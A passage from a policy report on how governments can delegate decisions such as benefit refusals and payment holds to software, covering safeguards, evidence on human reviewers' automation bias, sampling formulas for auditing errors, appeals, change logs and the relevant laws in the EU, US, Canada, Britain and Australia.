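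Four questions cover most of the concerns these objections share. The questions apply to a particular power, such as stopping a payment, rather than to a whole ministry.

- **How far do people agree on the goal?** A useful check is whether the opposition would keep the same goal if it won the next election.
- **Can anyone check the outcome?** Someone outside the agency should be able to find out whether a decision was right, at a reasonable cost.
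- **Can the government undo an error?** Repaying money may not be enough if the person has already lost their home.
- **How much force does the power carry?** This depends on what the state can take from a person, and on how many people one changed instruction could affect.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a machine's accuracy in pursuing a goal doesn't help if people disagree about the goal. The table applies the questions to four powers, using the degrees of delegation from the building-permit example.

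| Power | Agreement on the goal | Checking the outcome | Undoing an error | Force | Furthest reasonable delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | High: pay each bill once | Easy, from orders and deliveries | Usually easy | Low | Decides, subject to appeal |
| Scoring bids | High on price, lower on quality | Hard, because the losers never do the work | Easy only before signing | Medium | Drafts scores for approval |
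| Refusing benefits | Fairly high, where the law is clear | Possible, but many people never appeal | Money can be repaid, but not every harm | High | Drafts refusals for approval |
| Setting the national budget | Low | Very hard | Partly, in later years | Very high | Advises |

Software can safely hold back payment on a suspected duplicate invoice if the supplier can quickly reach someone who can release the money. A large company will barely notice a week's delay, but a small one may need the money for wages, so the agency should set a short deadline for checking the invoice.

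A program can score the price of a bid without help. Quality is harder to score, and if a panel must approve the program's marks, an official on it could add the points his brother-in-law needs to win. The panel should therefore have to publish a reason whenever it changes a mark. Standard goods such as printer paper need less review, because buyers largely agree on what good paper is and can return a bad batch.

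Benefit decisions are easier to delegate if the agency separates approvals from refusals. Software can approve clear claims alone, while an official decides every claim it would refuse. In a hypothetical office, each official works 1,500 hours a year and spends 45 minutes on a claim, so deciding 100,000 claims a year by hand takes 50 officials. If software approves 80,000 of them, the other 20,000 take 10 officials, and the office keeps most of the saving from full automation. Wrong approvals would still cost money, and dishonest claimants would learn which claims the software approves, so officials would also need to check some approvals at random.

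The national budget does badly on all four questions. Parties compete in elections largely because they disagree about the budget's goals, and nobody can rerun a year to see whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. A later budget can restore a school's funding, but it can't give pupils back the year of teaching they missed. Even using AI only for advice requires care, since a biased model changed how people divided money in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues.

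Some budget work is much better suited to being handed over. Everyone wants an accurate revenue forecast, for instance, and the year-end accounts show how close it was. A finance ministry could therefore let software produce the forecast while ministers and parliament decide how to divide the money. The ministry would still have to watch for pressure to make the forecast optimistic, because a government that expects more revenue can promise more spending.

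## Overseeing the system and correcting its mistakes

A government that lets software approve claims or withhold payments needs a way to find and undo the software's mistakes. Most governments plan to have a person approve each decision. Experiments suggest that this review often works badly, and an agency still needs other safeguards before and after launch.

### Safeguards in order of use

An agency first needs legal authority both to let a computer make the decision and to use the rule the computer applies. For years before the Robodebt scheme, Australian law had let the welfare agency use computer programs to make decisions, but no law allowed the scheme to average people's income.

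Next, the agency should publish what the system will decide, what it is meant to improve, and what result would lead the agency to stop using it. If the agency waits for the results before setting that last condition, the people setting it will already have spent the money and may want to justify the purchase. A published purpose also makes it easier to notice when a tool bought to find duplicate payments starts ranking claimants by risk.

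The agency can then test the system on past cases that its developers haven't seen. Specialists should first decide a few hundred of these cases again, because the old decisions contain officials' mistakes and a system can score well by repeating them.

After that, the system and officials can decide the same new claims for some weeks, with only the officials' decisions taking effect. Suppose they decide 5,000 claims and disagree on 300. Someone else can examine those 300 without knowing which answers came from the software. That person should also read some of the claims on which they agreed, in case the system and the officials made the same mistake. Testing on old cases can't replace this step. Amsterdam's welfare model looked fair on past data and then showed the opposite bias on new applications.

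At launch, the system should handle only a small share of claims, perhaps one in 20, so that a serious fault harms far fewer people. If the agency picks those claims at random, it can compare their outcomes fairly with the rest.

Once the system is in full use, the agency has to keep checking samples of its decisions, hear appeals and open its records to independent auditors. It also needs the power and the staff to have people make the decisions again.

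### A person who approves each decision

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions for the human overseer. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall results. US policymakers increasingly rely on keeping a person in the loop, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). This approach appears in the White House's national framework for AI and in state bills.

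In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made entirely by software, some stress that officials may overrule it, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that the evidence suggests people can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because human sign-off helps both the agency and its supplier avoid blame.

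He would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human review works. The public would then review and approve the plan before it could go ahead. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency. But the first flaw he identifies is a claim about how people behave, and experimental results on that are more mixed than his conclusion suggests.

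### Do officials simply agree with the machine?

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, people on simulated flights followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and checked other instruments less when they had the automation. In 2019 Green and Yiling Chen gave online participants details of criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge how reliable the score was.

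*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks, and such participants have little reason to try hard. The evidence for bias was much weaker when specialists did tasks close to their real jobs, and all four studies that found no bias had tested specialists on suitable tasks. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

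Experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people would follow a prediction of a teacher's performance when other evidence contradicted it. Participants didn't defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect was about as strong when the prediction came from a human expert as when it came from the algorithm. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, also found no greater deference to the algorithm, but it didn't reproduce the effect of the teacher's ethnicity. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

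In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock crime-prediction system, Dutch police officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. Officers like these may well catch a recommendation that looks absurd, but they would also reject a correct one that challenged a prejudice.

The largest of these experiments involved about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system programmed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who ran the study, put the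 rate at 55 percent for both.

The participants rejected nearly half of the suggestions, but they were no more likely to reject the biased ones. An agency could therefore be wrong to treat a high rate of overruling as proof of careful review. In interviews, participants often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and an official with a savings target might similarly put savings first.

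### What a reviewer adds

A reviewer can correct wrong decisions but can also spoil right ones. Suppose a system gets a share e of yes-or-no decisions wrong. The reviewer catches a share c of those and mistakenly overturns a share o of the correct ones. The final error rate is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

In the table, the reviewer catches 40 percent of the wrong decisions and overturns 2 percent of the right ones. Both figures are invented.

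| System's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 4.9% |
| 2% | about 3.2% |
| 1% | about 2.6% |

With these figures, a reviewer reduces errors if the system is wrong more than about 4.8 percent of the time, and adds errors if it is wrong less often than that. As a system improves, its reviewers have to become more careful about overruling it, although they see fewer mistakes to learn from.

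The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. If the reviewer sees only refusals, wrongly overruling one gives someone money they weren't entitled to, which is usually less serious than leaving an honest person without income. An agency could therefore reasonably accept a higher total error rate in return for fewer wrongful refusals.

Agencies can measure c and o by slipping old cases with known answers into reviewers' queues, some with the wrong recommendation attached. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The agency has to repeat the test because reviewers' behaviour changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2018 study in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

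### Where human judgement helped

The strongest evidence in favour of human judgement comes from American child protection. In one county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have a few minutes for each report and can investigate only about 30 percent. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 children or families. For randomly chosen reports, the team could consult an algorithm that scored, from 1 to 20, the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years.

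Later hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. Those teams investigated more of the children who later proved to be in danger and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or more children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score reduced the effort of looking up a family's history, so the workers could concentrate on what had changed.

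Teams with the score also investigated low-risk Black children less often, without a clear rise in harm. But Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample, and the reductions in health gaps between groups weren't statistically significant by the usual standard.

Grimon and Mills calculate that the teams that had the algorithm's score probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. The trial couldn't test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

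These workers had several advantages over a clerk who signs finished decisions. They had information about the current allegation that the algorithm lacked, understood what the score was based on, discussed each case with colleagues, and weren't given a draft decision to approve. Grimon and Mills think the extra information and the group discussion may have been crucial, but the trial wasn't designed to separate their effects.

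A benefits office could reproduce some of this by letting reviewers phone claimants and see which facts the software used, and by having two people discuss difficult refusals. It would also have to give reviewers time and protect them from managers who count every overruled decision as a delay. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes "encircling" benefits software with human oversight, which fits this evidence better than placing one person at the end of the process.

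### How many decisions to check

To find out how often a system wrongly refuses people, an agency can draw refusals at random and have experienced officials decide them again. The number it needs is

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected error rate and d is the acceptable margin. For 95 percent confidence, z is 1.96, which means that about 95 of every 100 such samples would give a range containing the true rate. If the agency expects a rate near 2 percent and wants to know it to within half a percentage point, then

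n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 3,012

If officials find that 60 of 3,012 refusals were wrong, the estimated error rate is 2 percent, and the true rate is probably between 1.5 and 2.5 percent.

An agency that refuses a million claims a year needs about the same sample as one that refuses 100,000. At 45 minutes a case, reviewing the sample would keep one and a half officials busy for a year. Narrowing the margin of error to a quarter of a point would require four times as many cases, or about 12,000.

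The overall sample doesn't measure error rates precisely for small groups. If one group accounts for a tenth of refusals, only about 300 of its cases will be in the sample, and the margin of error for that group will be about 1.6 percentage points. An agency that wants to compare error rates fairly has to draw extra cases from smaller groups.

The officials who recheck the cases shouldn't see the system's answer. They should also contact some of the claimants, because otherwise they may repeat a mistake caused by a document that never reached the file.

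Spreading the sample over the year helps the agency notice sudden faults. It could check 58 refusals a week, or about 3,000 a year. If the true error rate were 2 percent, the agency would find four or more errors in a week only about once in 35 weeks. If a faulty update raised the rate to 8 percent, the agency would find that many in about seven weeks out of ten. If it investigated whenever it found four or more in a week, it would have about a 90 percent chance of noticing the fault within two weeks.

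### Why appeals miss most errors

Appeals let people correct their own cases but, as in the earlier example of false debts, reveal only some of the errors. If e is the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and w the share of those who win, the agency observes

e × a × w

In a hypothetical case where 2 percent of refusals are wrong, 10 percent of the people wrongly refused appeal, and 70 percent of those appeals succeed, successful appeals amount to 0.14 percent of all refusals. The agency therefore sees about one in 14 of its errors.

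The trend in successful appeals can mislead too. Suppose the agency installs a new version that wrongly refuses 3 percent of people, and also moves its letters online, which halves the share who appeal. Successful appeals then fall to about 0.1 percent of refusals. A manager who watched only appeals would report that errors had fallen by a quarter, although wrongful refusals had risen by half.

People whose claims were wrongly approved have no reason to appeal, so the agency learns almost nothing about these errors from appeals. Those who do appeal may be the most educated or best advised, which could mislead the agency about whom its errors affect.

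A successful appeal can reveal mistakes in other cases. If a tribunal finds that the software misread a type of payslip, the agency can search its records for other people with that type of payslip and correct any wrong decisions without waiting for them to complain.

### Changes to the instructions

Editing one sentence of a system's instructions can affect every decision it makes, so permission to change them should be at least as restricted as permission to make large payments.

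One person could write a change, and another, who reports to a different manager, could approve it. The new version would have to pass the system's earlier tests before taking effect. Ministers would have to give their orders in writing. Every decision would carry the number of the version that made it, so the agency could later find all the cases a faulty version had decided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses "tracing" for the related requirement that a system's behaviour lead back to a person who understood and could influence it.

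The log of changes needs protection from the people it records. One method gives each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint:

fingerprintₖ = H(fingerprintₖ₋₁, entryₖ)

H is a standard function whose result, the fingerprint, changes completely if even one letter of the input changes. Anyone who rewrites an old entry therefore has to recalculate every later fingerprint. If the national audit office receives the latest fingerprint each day, it can tell if someone has altered the log. This method can't show whether a recorded change was a good one, and it can't detect unrecorded ones. To find unrecorded changes, auditors can run a fixed set of cases through the live system without warning and compare the results with earlier ones.

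Agencies that rent a language model from a supplier also face the risk that the supplier will update or withdraw it. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available until the agency has tested the new one.

### Getting information from suppliers

Suppliers often treat how their software works as a trade secret. Bunnell (2021), in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, warns that US courts strongly protect such secrets while state open-records laws are weak, so software with basic flaws can escape scrutiny. He argues that independent state and local agencies should regulate the software.

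In 2017 a federal judge considered a Houston school district's use of a company's secret formula to rate teachers, who could lose their jobs over a low score but couldn't check their scores. The judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial and suggested that if a secret formula prevents a fair procedure, a court can strike down the agency's policy without making the company reveal the formula. The company may still lose the agency as a customer.

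A government can negotiate oversight rights more easily before it signs a contract. It can refuse to buy a system unless auditors may examine the instructions, test results and logs, and unless it may publish error rates. With a language model, the right to run tests is more useful than a copy of the model, because an expert couldn't predict the model's errors by studying the copy.

### Keeping the ability to switch back

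An official who can stop the system needs to know in advance when to do so. For example, a rule could require the official to stop automatic decisions if the weekly sample contains four or more wrongful refusals two weeks in a row and nobody can explain them.

Stopping the software leaves its earlier decisions in force. Debt collectors may still be pursuing people over letters the software sent months earlier. The agency also has to suspend those debts, find the affected cases and reopen them.

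Then someone has to handle new claims. In the earlier hypothetical office, software approves 80,000 of the 100,000 claims a year and ten officials decide the rest. Without the software, those ten can decide about 1,700 of the 8,300 claims that arrive each month, so the backlog grows by about 6,700 a month. The official in charge might keep a faulty system running because switching it off looked worse.

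The office could have officials decide one in ten of the clear claims by hand, which would take four more people. This would keep the officials in practice and let the office keep comparing their decisions with the software's. Fourteen officials still couldn't do the work of 50, so the office would also need an earlier version of the software to return to, or trained staff to borrow from other departments.

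### European law

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who qualifies for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives as examples a system that only makes a recommendation to an official and one that flags applications for possible fraud. It doesn't count a program that decides which office should handle a claim, or one that assesses claims from companies, as high-risk.

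In the Commission's view, software that summarises medical reports for a benefits official is also exempt, provided that the official reviews the relevant information in the original reports. But a summary tends to discourage officials from reading the originals, and summaries can be biased, as the study of London care notes found.

An authority that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and must keep its logs for at least six months, which may be too short for someone who discovers an error years later. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires public authorities to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, adds that they must tell the people affected that they use it. Anyone significantly harmed by a resulting decision can ask for an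 explanation of the system's role.

Almost none of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use by the new date, unless the design changes significantly. A government that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for more than two and a half years. It is unclear whether rewriting an AI system's instructions would count as a significant design change.

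The act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging. The act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment but not scoring companies' bids or dividing a budget.

The amendment does strengthen enforcement against some suppliers. When the same company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office can inspect the company's premises, order it to provide access to the system and explain it, and impose daily penalties, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. If a ministry builds its own system on a rented model, national authorities generally supervise it. Member states were still designating these authorities, according to a 2026 European Commission report.

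Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in a case about Schufa, a German credit-rating company, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that officials nearly always follow could count as an automated decision, even though a person formally approves the outcome.

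Article 22 has a large exception for governments. A national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and the article doesn't require these to include human review. The court also didn't specify how heavily a lender or official must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. In 2025 it ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure actually used to score them. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh the company's interest against the person's.

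### Rules elsewhere

In the United States, the president's budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It governs federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained overseers and a way to appeal, and they must stop using systems that fall short. But an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers, and an agency may argue that its software wasn't a principal basis for a decision. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and food assistance, so it wouldn't have covered Michigan's or Arkansas's systems. A later administration can also withdraw it without Congress's approval.

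Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire that rates an automated system's impact at one of four levels, and to publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people about the automation and explain decisions to them. But the department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire, and the directive doesn't apply to the provinces, which run most social assistance.

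Britain loosened its law on automated decisions in February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can now generally make fully automated decisions if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so an agency has more freedom to automate housing support than disability benefits. A decision is fully automated under the act if there was no "meaningful human involvement", but officials and courts still have to work out how much review is meaningful.

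In Australia, the Robodebt inquiry recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Parliament has already passed a much narrower change. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or help to make, and what personal information the programs use. They don't have to tell each person that a program affected their case, or explain the result.

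None of these rules sets a maximum rate of wrongful decisions or requires an agency to measure its own rate with a random sample of a given size. An agency could keep all the required documents and still not know how often it wrongly refuses people.

### Registers and impact assessments in practice

Governments have often been slow to complete even the documents. Britain made its register of algorithms compulsory for central government departments in early 2024, but by January 2025 it contained only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. This doesn't prove that departments broke the rule, since some may have had no qualifying systems to register, but 33 is implausibly few for the whole of government.

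The Netherlands offers better evidence because its Court of Audit looked for the systems itself. In 2024 it found 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations. Only 5 percent were in the public register, and the organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. The law didn't yet require most of the systems to be registered.

In the United States, GAO checked the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Canada published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025, with more than 400 entries, but departments had published only a few dozen impact assessments. Many of the registered systems may not need an assessment because they probably don't make or support decisions about people, but an outsider can't easily tell which ones do.

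A register would be more reliable if agencies couldn't pay for a system until it was listed. Finance ministries already block payments that lack an order number, and they could also block software invoices that lack a registration number. Each entry should include the latest sampled error rate and its date, so that a claimant's lawyer could see whether anyone had checked the system since its last update.
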